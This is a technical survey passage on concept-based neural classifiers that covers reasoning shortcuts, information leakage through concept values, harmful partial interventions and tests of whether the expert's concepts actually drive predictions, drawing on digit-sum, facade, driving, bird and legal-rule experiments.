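By the paper's looser standard, 8 of these pairs are not errors because they only reorder or reverse the concepts (two orders, each with four ways of reversing), which leaves 208 joint shortcuts. For a harder task, predicting whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts when the rule is supplied and about 100,000 when it is learned.

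The odd-sum task also shows what such a shortcut might look like. Only the parity of each digit matters, so the extractor can output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Suppose the training data include every combination of parities except an even digit followed by an odd one. The inference layer can then get every training label right by subtracting the second value from the first, which gives 0 for equal parities and 1 for odd followed by even. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is neither 0 nor 1.

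When the researchers trained a concept bottleneck model on such data without concept labels, its F1 score was 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on the kind it had not. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections.

Their theory also implies that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and inference layer. This requires that the layer never gains from spreading probability over concept vectors that lead to different labels. That condition doesn't hold for concept-based models in general, but the researchers show that it holds for most of the architectures they tested.

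### Where the architecture does settle the meaning

The counts for the driving task and the Gothic rule assume that an extractor can turn any concept vector into any other. Some architectures make most of these remappings impossible, and for some tasks this restriction, together with correct labels, is enough to guarantee correct grounding.

In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) study tasks in which the same classifier reads each of *M* inputs separately, such as two pictures of digits. They call the rule *M*-unambiguous if applying it to the same value repeated *M* times, as in 3 + 3, always gives different labels for different values.

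Addition passes because two copies of the same digit give a different sum for each digit, from 0 for two 0s to 18 for two 9s. A classifier that reads 3 as 7 will eventually be shown a pair of 3s and answer 14 instead of 6, and training will penalise it. This gives a lower bound on the label error. Suppose the classifier misreads a share *r* of all digits. There are 90 ways to mistake one digit for another, so at least one of these mistakes occurs with probability *r*/90 or more. Two pictures drawn independently will both be misread in this way with probability (*r*/90)² or more, and each time the sum will be wrong. The label error can therefore vanish only if *r* vanishes too.

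Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, as the label error approaches zero, the concept error is at most proportional to the *M*-th root of the label error. For sums they prove a much better bound, proportional to the label error itself, because changing any one digit changes the sum. Products are unambiguous, but changing one digit can leave the product the same, as with 0 × 1 × 1 and 0 × 1 × 2. A network can learn the digits from products as well, but the guarantee requires more examples.

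Correct labels for XOR (exclusive or) do not guarantee correct concepts. The label is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, so two 0s and two 1s get the same label. Marconato and colleagues count 16 remappings that keep every label correct when an extractor sees both bits at once, and 15 of them are shortcuts. Reading each bit separately with one shared classifier eliminates 14 of these shortcuts. The remaining one reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, which gets every concept wrong while keeping all the labels correct.

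For addition, sharing the classifier is essential. A network that takes in both pictures together could report a 3 and a 1 as a 1 and a 3, and the sum would still be correct. The theorem also assumes that the developers know the rule, that the inputs are independent draws from one source, that some classifier the network can learn gets every label right, and that the range of classifiers it can learn is not too rich. Independence makes pairs of equal digits turn up. The training set with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 contains no such pair, which is why sharing the classifier did not ensure that the digits were read correctly.

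Suppose a shared classifier must learn to identify elements cropped from the MonuMAI photographs using only the style labels. A facade with two ogee arches and a facade with two trefoil arches are both Gothic, so the historian's rule is ambiguous. No other rule would fix this, because with fourteen elements and four styles, at least two elements must lead to the same style, and the classifier has no way to learn which is which.

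The driving task doesn't even have the right form, because the pedestrian and the red light are in the same photograph and the extractor has to compute two different values from it. If the "pedestrian" value could depend only on pedestrians and the "red light" value only on red lights, only the correct reading of the 27 would remain. But to build an extractor with that restriction, an engineer would already need a way to tell pedestrians from red lights. In digit addition, somebody has already done the corresponding work by supplying each digit as a separate picture.

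### What the negative results assume

The theorem that more data doesn't help assumes what Marconato and colleagues call completeness, meaning that the true concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the label. For the counts, they also assume that one can read the true concepts from the image without ambiguity, and that the rules give each concept vector exactly one label. Real photographs sometimes violate each of these assumptions. A van may hide half of a pedestrian, and a car and a bus may have the same list of parts. But blurred pictures and incomplete concepts seem unlikely to make the concepts' meanings easier to determine.

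A more serious doubt is whether the extractor can learn any function, as the counts assume. Real networks tend to treat similar images alike. Some of the 26 driving shortcuts would require the network to label a pedestrian as present when the road is otherwise clear but as absent when the light is red, which is an odd thing to learn. The raw counts therefore probably overstate how many shortcuts training is likely to reach.

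This does not help against shortcuts that are as easy to learn as the correct concepts, or easier. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights needs the same two detectors as the correct extractor, with the names exchanged, and a network that turns on one value for either hazard needn't distinguish them at all. Bortolotti and colleagues find signs of such simplification in the odd-sum task. They measure collapse, the share of the available concept values that the extractor never uses. Two of their models had a collapse of 0.80, as one would expect if they had mapped the ten digits to two values.

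### How often shortcuts occur

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, collected eight tasks under the name rsbench. Some involve arithmetic with handwritten digits, and others involve logical patterns in pictures of coloured shapes. Two are driving tasks, one with real dashcam images and one with simulated scenes. In both, the predictor must infer which of four actions are permitted from about twenty interrelated concepts. According to the rsbench paper, the rules of both driving tasks would allow shortcuts even if the training data contained every combination of concepts and labels.

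Takemura and colleagues searched all eight tasks for shortcuts, stopping at 10,000. They did this once with no restriction on the readings and once with the requirement that the extractor use each concept value exactly once, which prevents it from reading two different things as the same:

| Task | Shortcuts, any reading | Shortcuts, each value used once |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 |
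| Selected sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| Systems of equations with digits | 4 | 0 |
| Matching objects in 3D scenes | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| Driving, real images | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| Driving, simulated images | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

For digits from 0 to 4, the constraints 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 force the extractor to read 0 and 1 correctly. It can still read 2, 3 and 4 correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Both wrong readings give two digits the same value, so the extra requirement removes them.

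All eight tasks have shortcuts, and six still have them under the stricter requirement. These counts don't show how common shortcuts are in general, because rsbench includes these tasks for being prone to shortcuts. A full training set could also rule out many of the readings behind the large numbers. For the last four tasks in the table, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples each, and for the coloured shapes they also reduced the number of concepts.

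A task that allows shortcuts need not produce them, so it is important to look at trained networks as well. In the paper on learned inference layers, Bortolotti and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules, with a concept bottleneck model that had to learn them. Neither had concept labels, and both read each digit or object separately. These are the average F1 scores:

| Task | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Bottleneck: labels | Bottleneck: concepts |
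|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Class of a 3D scene | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The first row agrees with the theory, since full digit addition has no shortcuts for a shared classifier and both models learned the digits from the sums alone. In the other two tasks, the labels were nearly perfect in three of four cases, but the concepts were poor in all four. DeepProbLog, with the correct rules, had much better concepts than the bottleneck model in the odd-sum task, but only slightly better ones for the 3D scenes. The bottleneck model's inference layer was also poor. When the researchers gave it the true concepts, suitably reordered, it scored 0.54 in the odd-sum task, about chance level, and 0.01 for the 3D scenes.

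No comparable figures exist for applications outside the laboratory. Marconato and colleagues list many published cases in which ordinary training led to shortcuts, but say it is difficult to gauge how often this happens in real-world use. Measuring the frequency would require concept labels, and the problem arises because those labels are missing.

### Whether it matters if the labels are right

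Marconato and colleagues largely accept the objection that a predictor with a shortcut does everything it was built to do. They write that shortcuts are not an issue if a user wants only accurate labels that comply with the rules. A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights but stops for both is as safe as one that tells them apart, as long as the rule stays the same.

The objection is weaker where the shortcut depends on gaps in the training data. The extractor that reads 4 as 3 and 2 as 4 gets 4 + 2 wrong even under the rule it was trained with. Complying with the rule doesn't help in such cases, because the predictor applies it correctly to the wrong digits.

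Wrong concepts matter even when the labels are right, because most people who choose a neuro-symbolic predictor also want to read its reasons and use its concepts elsewhere. If the car with the swapped concepts stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would include a red light that isn't there. Further training can spread the confusion. Marconato and colleagues describe a predictor that learns a new rule about stop signs and comes to equate stop signs with its already corrupted concept of a red light.

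Wrong concepts also affect formal verification, though less visibly. Engineers can translate a network into logic and prove statements such as "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian". The proof relies on the extractor's concept of a pedestrian. If that concept responds to red lights instead, the engineers have proved only that the car stops at red lights.

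## How information outside the expert's concepts reaches the label

Reasoning shortcuts are mainly a danger when nobody has labelled the concepts. Leakage can occur even when experts have labelled every concept and the extractor predicts them accurately. It happens when concept values carry information about the label beyond the concepts' intended meaning. The predicted label then depends on things the expert never listed, even though the network computes it only from the values of her concepts.

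### A code inside a correct score

Suppose a model has a single concept, "pointed arch", and must separate Gothic from Renaissance facades. Every training facade has a pointed arch. Half are Gothic, and half are Renaissance fronts that kept an arch from an older building. A model that used only the presence of the arch would be right half the time.

Suppose the extractor outputs 0.9 for the arches on Gothic facades and 0.7 for those on Renaissance facades, perhaps because it also responds to the carving around them. Both values count as "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. The inference layer computes the score 10 · (*ĉ* − 0.8), which is +1 for the Gothic facades and −1 for the Renaissance facades, and outputs "Gothic" when the score is positive. Every label is correct, but the labels depend only on the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, because the concept is present on both kinds of facade.

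Intervening on the concept's value reveals the code. If a historian looks at one of the Renaissance facades, agrees that it has a pointed arch and replaces 0.7 with the true value, 1, the score rises to +2 and the label wrongly changes to Gothic, even though she only confirmed what the model had already detected.

In joint training, this code can lower the combined loss. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the model gives the correct style a probability of 0.73, for a label loss of 0.31. If the extractor output 0.9 for every arch, the inference layer could do no better than chance, and the label loss would be 0.69. The code raises the average concept loss from 0.11 to 0.23, so it lowers the combined loss whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 3. A larger λ makes the difference between the extractor's outputs smaller but need not remove it. The extractor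 can output 0.90 and 0.89 instead, which raises the average concept loss by less than 0.006, and the inference layer can magnify the difference with larger weights.

Rounding both values to 1 before they reach the inference layer would destroy the code. It would also discard useful information, since a soft score of 0.6 can represent real doubt about whether there is an arch behind the ivy, but the inference layer cannot distinguish doubt from code. In sequential training, the label loss no longer affects the extractor, so it does not push the extractor to create a code. The inference layer can still use any differences that happen to exist, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, note that sequentially trained models are known to leak about as much as jointly trained ones.

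EXPLANet also seems to allow such information to reach the label, although this is an inference from its design and not a reported finding. Its detector was trained before the inference layer, so it was never trained to encode the style in its output. But its confidence may vary with the style anyway. If ornament partly hides the rounded arches on Baroque facades, the detector might give them 0.6 where it gives plain Renaissance arches 0.9, and the inference layer could learn to use the difference. Adding up the confidences obscures this difference, since two plain arches and three ornate ones would both total 1.8. The RetinaNet version can pass on more information, because it keeps all fourteen probabilities for each box, so a doorway also adds a little to the entries for the thirteen other elements.

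Leakage would probably improve EXPLANet's accuracy little on facades, because the true list of elements nearly determines the style. There is more room for it to help on PASCAL-Part, where cars and buses have the same parts. One could test for leakage by rounding each summed confidence to 0 or 1, retraining the inference layer and measuring how far accuracy falls. Some of the fall would come from losing the counts, though, and these may not be leakage, since a historian might well accept the number of arches as a reason.

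### Measuring leakage

Researchers demonstrated the problem within a year of the paper that revived concept bottleneck models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to show that an extractor can predict a concept accurately while using features that don't belong to it. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues showed the same year that soft concept values let the inference layer use information about other concepts or about the label.

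To put a number on leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much a concept's predicted value reveals about the label with how much its true value reveals. They use mutual information, *I*, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another, and entropy, *H*, which is the uncertainty at the start. The concepts-task leakage score of concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ, *y*) / *H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*) / *H*(*y*))

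In the example with the pointed arch, the true value is 1 on every facade and so carries no information about the style, which makes the second term 0. The predicted value fully determines the style, so the first term is 1 and the score is 1, its maximum. A companion score measures interconcept leakage, for instance whether the predicted values for ogee and trefoil arches are more closely related than the true values are. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) takes a related approach and constructs artificial data for checking such measures. The labels in this data depend on the true concepts and on an extra term of adjustable strength.

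Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models that got nearly the same results in ordinary evaluation. They then gave each model's inference layer the true concept values and compared its accuracy with that of a layer trained on true values from the start. The data sets were a table of artificial numbers and two collections of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. "Soft" models pass on probabilities between 0 and 1, and "logit" models pass on unbounded scores.

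| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Artificial table | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

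Both models for the 3D shapes predicted almost every concept and label correctly. But one lost 67 percentage points of accuracy when its inference layer received the true concept values instead of the predicted ones, because that layer depended on other information in the predicted values. The leakage scores distinguished the two models in every pair.

Across a larger set of models, the concepts-task score correlated with this loss of accuracy on all eight versions of the data. The correlation ranged from 0.84 for one version of the 3D shapes down to 0.49 for photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data in the study. For the skin lesions, the score is at best a rough guide. An older measure had weaker correlations, from 0.82 down to −0.06. It also indicated leakage in models that cannot have any, because they pass on only 0s and 1s from a separately trained extractor.

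Parisini and colleagues also varied the suspected causes one at a time. Leakage fell as λ rose, but levelled off above zero. When λ was around 10 or more, training began to fail, and on the artificial table only three runs in five reached 90% label accuracy. The minimum leakage was higher in logit models than in soft ones, presumably because unbounded scores can encode more extra information.

An inference layer that is too simple also causes leakage. When the researchers made the true relation between concepts and label nonlinear but kept a linear layer, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. A linear layer's weights are easy to read, but they may not show all the reasoning, because the extractor may do part of it and encode it in the concept values. The linear layer in *Greybox XAI* avoids this problem because it was trained on the true elements.

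### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

Rounding removes codes within a value, but it can't ensure that the value depends on the right part of the picture. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by changing images in three ways. They treat the problem as separate from leakage, because an extractor may respond to irrelevant regions without learning anything about the label. But it has a similar effect on the condition of no other route, because if the "pointed arch" value responds to the stonework beside the door, the stonework can influence the predicted style.

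In the harshest test, the researchers left a concept's own region untouched and searched for the changes to the rest of the image that moved its predicted value most. They used artificial pictures with a square or a triangle at each of up to eight positions. The shapes were independent, so none gave a clue to any other. All the extractors, which had three to seven layers, predicted the concepts perfectly. Yet changes outside a concept's region moved its predicted value by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer networks. These figures describe the worst case, because such a search can produce unrealistic pictures.

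In a gentler test that used only real examples, Raman and colleagues looked for two images in which a concept had the same true value but the extractor's predictions for it differed as much as possible. The differences shrank when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, the average difference was 0.06 for the artificial pictures and 0.14 for photographs. They also prove that if a concept is closely correlated with enough others, some extractor can predict it with little error from those others alone. For example, if every trefoil arch in a collection shared its facade with an ogee arch, a network could do well on trefoils without learning what one looks like.

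The most informative test for photographs was to black out part of the image. On the bird photographs, covering the part that a concept describes changed the concept's predicted value by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. When the tail was covered, the extractor still predicted its colour, evidently from the head and body. The difference was larger on photographs of everyday scenes (0.144 against 0.095) and almost zero for a bird model whose concepts came from a language model instead of annotators (0.053 against 0.052).

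The bird result may be partly due to the labels, which describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so an extractor that recognised the species from the head would score well on the tail. Experts also use context. A historian who sees half an arch behind scaffolding will infer the rest from the building. Raman and colleagues reply that a value inferred this way is useless as an explanation because it reflects correlations rather than the presence of the concept. That seems right for a classifier whose concepts are supposed to be the evidence for its label. If it inferred the pointed arch from the building's generally Gothic appearance, citing the arch as the reason for "Gothic" is circular.

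### When the expert's list is incomplete

In the example with the pointed arch, the code was useful because the list of concepts was too short. Parisini and colleagues describe a more serious case, a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts assessed on a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept on the list records. If the model can detect signs of spread in the input, training will favour encoding them in the tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade will then also change the model's hidden estimate of the spread.

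A list of concepts is complete if the input *X* adds no information about the label *Y* once the concepts *C* are known, or *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = 0. Parisini and colleagues deleted concepts to test the effect of an incomplete list. The accuracy of an inference layer trained on true concept values fell from 100% to 83.6% when only 22 of the 112 bird attributes were kept, and from 99.9% to 84.0% when only ten of the eighteen skin-lesion concepts were kept. Models trained on shortened lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. At low λ, they stayed about as accurate as models with the full list because leakage made up for the missing concepts, but at high λ their accuracy fell.

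Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, let the most information from outside the expert's concepts reach the label. According to results that Parisini and colleagues cite, removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. This makes it hard to argue that the model decides by its concepts.

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect some of the concepts missing from an expert's list by finding contradictions among those already on it. In its example, someone who believes the Earth is flat navigates by her distances to the North and South Poles, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. On a round Earth, a traveller who descends below the surface gets closer to both. Depth, which is missing from her list, changes both distances in the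 same direction, contradicting her belief that they are opposed. The paper calls this contradiction frustration.

The method for finding such contradictions in a network compares the directions that represent the known concepts with other directions that a second, unsupervised network has extracted from the same internal activity. A pair of known concepts is frustrated if the sign of their similarity differs from the sign implied by their similarities to some third direction. For example, the two distances are both negatively related to depth, so they should be positively related to each other, but they are not. The comparison gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction. In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, the weighted score was significantly higher for the round Earth (*p* = 0.005), while an unweighted score did not differ significantly between the two (*p*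 = 0.12).

The flat Earth example also shows the method's limits. The task was to decide whether a treasure lay within a certain distance, and depth matters for that on a flat Earth too. Depth is also missing from the list of concepts there, but its absence creates no contradiction, so frustration would not reveal it. The biopsy model could likewise omit the spread of the cancer without any conflict among its listed concepts. A low frustration score is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete. For a more direct check, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues recommend training several inference layers of increasing complexity on the true concept values and seeing whether any predicts the label well enough.

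### The case for harmless leakage

If real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, banning leakage makes concept-based models inaccurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* therefore argues for controlling leakage instead of eliminating it. The paper considers leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the extra information in the concept values includes everything in the image that is informative about the label beyond the concepts. The second, localisation, is that each concept's own contribution is in the part of the representation that an intervention replaces, so that correcting the concept leaves the extra information intact.

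The paper's main example is a bird classifier with 22 concepts and 500 additional unlabelled values. Part of its training loss is the label loss computed after the true concepts replace all 22 predicted ones, which forces the inference layer to work with true values. This model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model restricted to the same 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the larger one gained more from interventions. On average, 4.31 of the five largest inference-layer weights for each species belonged to the same concepts in both models. The average was 4.45 for two restricted models that differed only in their random starting point.

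These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but they are weaker evidence that the model reasons as an expert would. The overlap covers only the five largest weights for each species, and hundreds of smaller weights can together have a large effect. The model also has 500 values that no expert has named, and these are a likely source of its 26-percentage-point advantage in accuracy. A user who read only the top five weights would see almost the same explanation for both models and would not learn why one is so much more accurate.

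Missing concepts may not account for the whole gap either. Parisini and colleagues got 83.6% using the true values of 22 bird concepts, so many of the restricted model's errors probably come from misreading concepts. The comparison is loose because the two papers may have kept different concepts and used different inference layers.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is better than none. The second point is fair, but the first confuses the model's prediction with the true label. A model without leakage may misidentify the bird, but its concepts fully explain its prediction, so it meets the condition that information reach the prediction only through the concepts.

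Interventions may also make a leaky model look better than it is. For each concept, a concept embedding model computes one list of numbers for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention selects the list that matches the truth. In two of five data sets, Parisini and colleagues found that the matching list contained more information about the label than the other one. Correcting a concept in such a model can improve the answer partly by adding hidden information about the label.

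### When the expert corrects only some concepts

A radiologist who uses a model with a hundred concepts will check and correct only the few that look doubtful. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that sufficiency and localisation do not make such corrections safe. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already acknowledged in his defence of leakage that the two conditions are not enough, because the outcome also depends on how the inference layer uses the values.

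In a small version of their construction, correcting a mispredicted concept can make the predicted label less accurate. Let the label be *y* = *c* + 3*u*, where *c* is a listed concept and *u* an unlisted one, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The extractor predicts *c* incorrectly one time in ten. An extra value *z* is 0 if the predicted concept and *u* are the same and 1 if they differ. The inference layer recovers *u* from the predicted concept and *z*, then computes the label.

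Suppose *c* is 1 and *u* is 0, so the right answer is 1, but the extractor predicts 0 for the concept. The predicted concept and *u* are the same, so *z* is 0. The inference layer correctly infers that *u* is 0 and answers 0, which is off by 1. An expert then corrects the concept to 1. Because *z* is still 0, the layer infers that *u* is the same as the corrected concept, 1, and answers 4, which is off by 3. Over all cases, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9.

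In this version, *z* falls well short of sufficiency. But if misreadings happen once in a thousand cases and *u* counts for 100 instead of 3, the shortfall is only about 0.01 bits, and corrections raise the average squared error from 0.001 to 10. The "arbitrarily large" harm in the theorem requires *u* to count for more and more. The theorem covers conditions that hold almost exactly, but does not establish what happens when sufficiency is perfect.

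Experiments on bird photographs suggest that the harm is common but small. Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained models on each, with extra unlabelled values alongside the concepts. They then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders, recording the average label loss after each step. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the label loss by 0.0198 on average. With the training loss from the defence of leakage, it lowered the label loss by 0.0019, as that paper would predict. Even with this training, in 91.2% of the orders the label loss was at some point higher than before any corrections.

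That percentage counts even the slightest increase. The largest increase from a partial correction averaged 0.0054, though a low average over many birds can include large increases for a few. The researchers then added a penalty for every step at which one more correction raises the loss. This cut that average to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. Harm of both kinds was greater where the list of concepts explained less of the label.

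### Limiting the number of concepts per decision

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) addresses leakage through the model's structure, by limiting how many concepts each decision uses. This helps readers of an explanation, who can check three reasons but not a hundred. The limit also restricts how much information hard concept values can carry. Five concepts that are each 0 or 1 have only 32 combinations, too few to tell 200 bird species apart in a single decision.

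Limiting the number of concepts prevents much less leakage when their values are soft. In the "pointed arch" example, the model had only one concept, and the difference between scores of 0.7 and 0.9 was enough to convey the style. A tight limit may even make leakage more likely. Most of the models that Parisini and colleagues trained on shortened concept lists leaked more, and the same could happen when the few permitted concepts don't settle the decision. The limit would have to be combined with hard values and an extractor that isn't trained on the label loss, and the model would then lose any accuracy it had gained from leakage.

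## Tests of whether the expert's reasons drive the output

Researchers test for the three conditions because accuracy on ordinary images does not show whether a classifier meets them. They either pick cases in which right and wrong reasons lead to different labels or change values inside the model. They then compare the resulting label with the one the expert's reasoning requires.

### Cases that a single condition decides

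In 1993, Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit to find out whether neural networks learn the rule behind a set of decisions. The benefit pays for visits to a spouse in hospital, and an applicant must meet six conditions:

- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men)
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have less than £3,000 in capital
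- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. The networks received twelve relevant facts about each applicant and 52 irrelevant numbers. After training on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible, they correctly classified about 99% of new cases of the same kind.

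The researchers then generated applicants who all met five of the conditions, so only the remaining one decided the case. When age and gender decided it, the networks were right 50 to 53% of the time, less than the 57.5% they would have scored by rejecting everyone. When patient type and distance decided it, they were right 50% of the time, the same as if they had accepted everyone.

The high score on ordinary cases came from the way the program generated them. For each ineligible applicant, it chose one condition to fail and filled in the other facts at random. In Bench-Capon's data, these applicants failed 4.1 conditions on average, and checking only four of the six conditions was enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly.

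Suppose an applicant is too young and the other facts are drawn at random from the value ranges in the newer study. The chance of having paid enough contributions is 6 in 32, of being the spouse 1 in 2, of being in the UK 1 in 2, and of having less than £3,000 about 3 in 10. All four hold for only 1.4% of such applicants, so a network that ignored age would still reject the other 98.6% for failing another condition. If it ignored distance too, it would still classify about 99.8% of all cases correctly.

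Steging and colleagues tried two remedies, more data and a different kind of case. In the second kind, every ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition. These are the approximate percentages of correct answers:

| Training cases | Ordinary cases | Age and gender decide | Patient type and distance decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99 | 50–53 | 50 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 60–65 | 64–67 |
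| 2,400 failing one condition | 96 | 86 | 86 |
| 50,000 failing one condition | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97 |

On the two single-condition tests, 2,400 cases of the second kind helped more than 50,000 ordinary ones did. If an applicant fails only the age condition, a network can't use another condition to reject her, so it has to learn the age condition to label her correctly. The networks could learn both conditions even from ordinary training cases when the researchers reduced the rule to age and distance and removed the irrelevant numbers. Accuracy was then at least 98% on every test.

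Plotting a network's output against age shows the age at which its decision changes. After training on cases that failed one condition, Bench-Capon's networks began accepting women at about 45 and men at about 50. The newer networks, trained on 50,000 such cases, switched at the correct ages.

Steging and colleagues found a similar failure with a real law. Under Dutch tort law, a person must repair damage if five conditions hold. One is imputability, which means the act must be attributable to that person. They described each case by ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about 35% of the possible cases, were 98 to 99% accurate on ordinary test cases. But when imputability alone decided the case, networks with three hidden layers classified 87.5% of the non-imputable cases as imputable.

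That figure doesn't quite match the paper's other results. Of the imputability test's 128 cases, 16 are non-imputable. If the networks got 87.5% of those 16 wrong, their accuracy would be about 89%, but the paper reports 91 to 94%. Even at those accuracies, the networks would have misjudged roughly half to three quarters of the non-imputable cases. A program that treated every act as imputable would score 87.5% on the same test, so even 94% is less impressive than it sounds.

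These experiments check correct use. The networks received the facts directly, so there was no concept extractor to misread them. In a classifier that starts from photographs, a low score could also come from wrong grounding. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so it works for ResNet-101 as well as for EXPLANet. But applying it to them would require photographs in which, for example, a pointed arch is the only reason to call the facade Gothic. If all those facades were also grey, a network could pass by using the colour.

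### Correcting the concept values

In a concept bottleneck model, a tester can change a concept without finding a new photograph. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats the response to such interventions as a practical test of whether the model uses its concepts correctly. To pass, the model must predict the label an expert would give when it receives the true concepts. The paper then restates the test as whether accuracy rises as the tester corrects more concepts, which is a weaker requirement.

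A rise in accuracy shows that the label depends on at least some of the concept values, and on balance in the right direction. It does not show that the model uses every important concept. The invented classifier gives the three Gothic arches no weight and outputs "Gothic" whenever the other eleven elements are absent. If its extractor wrongly labels a shadow on a Gothic cathedral as a porthole, the classifier outputs "not Gothic". Removing the porthole from the concept values corrects the label and raises accuracy, although the arches still have no effect on the output.

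The test also does not check grounding, because the correction overwrites the extractor's output. A model that confuses ogee arches with trefoil arches gives the right style both before and after the correction. To check properly whether the model uses concepts correctly, a tester should change one concept at a time and compare each new label with the expert's answer for that combination of elements. This takes more of the expert's time than measuring average accuracy, which needs only existing labels.

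Accuracy can also fall after a correction, which is a sign of leakage. But a rise in accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, and Verghese and colleagues proved that a correction that leaves other concepts wrong can increase the error. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes measuring leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the true concepts. In the example where every facade had a pointed arch, that is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points.

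Another test is to give the model deliberately wrong concept values. If the label depends on the concepts, correct values should improve the predictions and wrong ones should worsen them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares two models this way on bird photographs. A concept embedding model gained less from correct values than a model called LDCBM, and lost less when all its values were wrong. This suggests that more of the information behind the concept embedding model's predictions bypassed the concepts. The paper calls the result a measure of responsiveness because it is consistent with bypassing but does not measure leakage directly.

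A test of leakage cannot replace a test of grounding. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes models with wrong concepts and no measured leakage. It also describes models whose concept values are as accurate as possible but whose inference layer still uses extra information in those values.

### Exchanging stages between models

If two models use the same concepts with the same meanings, the inference layer of one should work with the concept extractor of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this idea into a test. They trained five models separately and combined the extractor *g* of model *b* with the inference layer *f* of model *a*:

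*ŷ* = *f*ₐ(*g*_b(*x*))

If model *b* has encoded extra information that only its own inference layer can decode, accuracy should fall when another layer replaces that one.

On the bird photographs, with labels for all 112 concepts, it hardly fell. Jointly trained models identified 70.7% of the birds with their own inference layers and 70.2% with those of other models. The results were very different for artificial pictures of coloured shapes when the researchers reduced λ, the weight on the concept loss. Each picture had one of five labels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. These are the percentages for jointly trained models:

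| λ | Label accuracy, own inference layer | Label accuracy, another model's layer | Label accuracy, true concept values | Agreement with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 33.8 | 56.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 23.3 | 51.6 |

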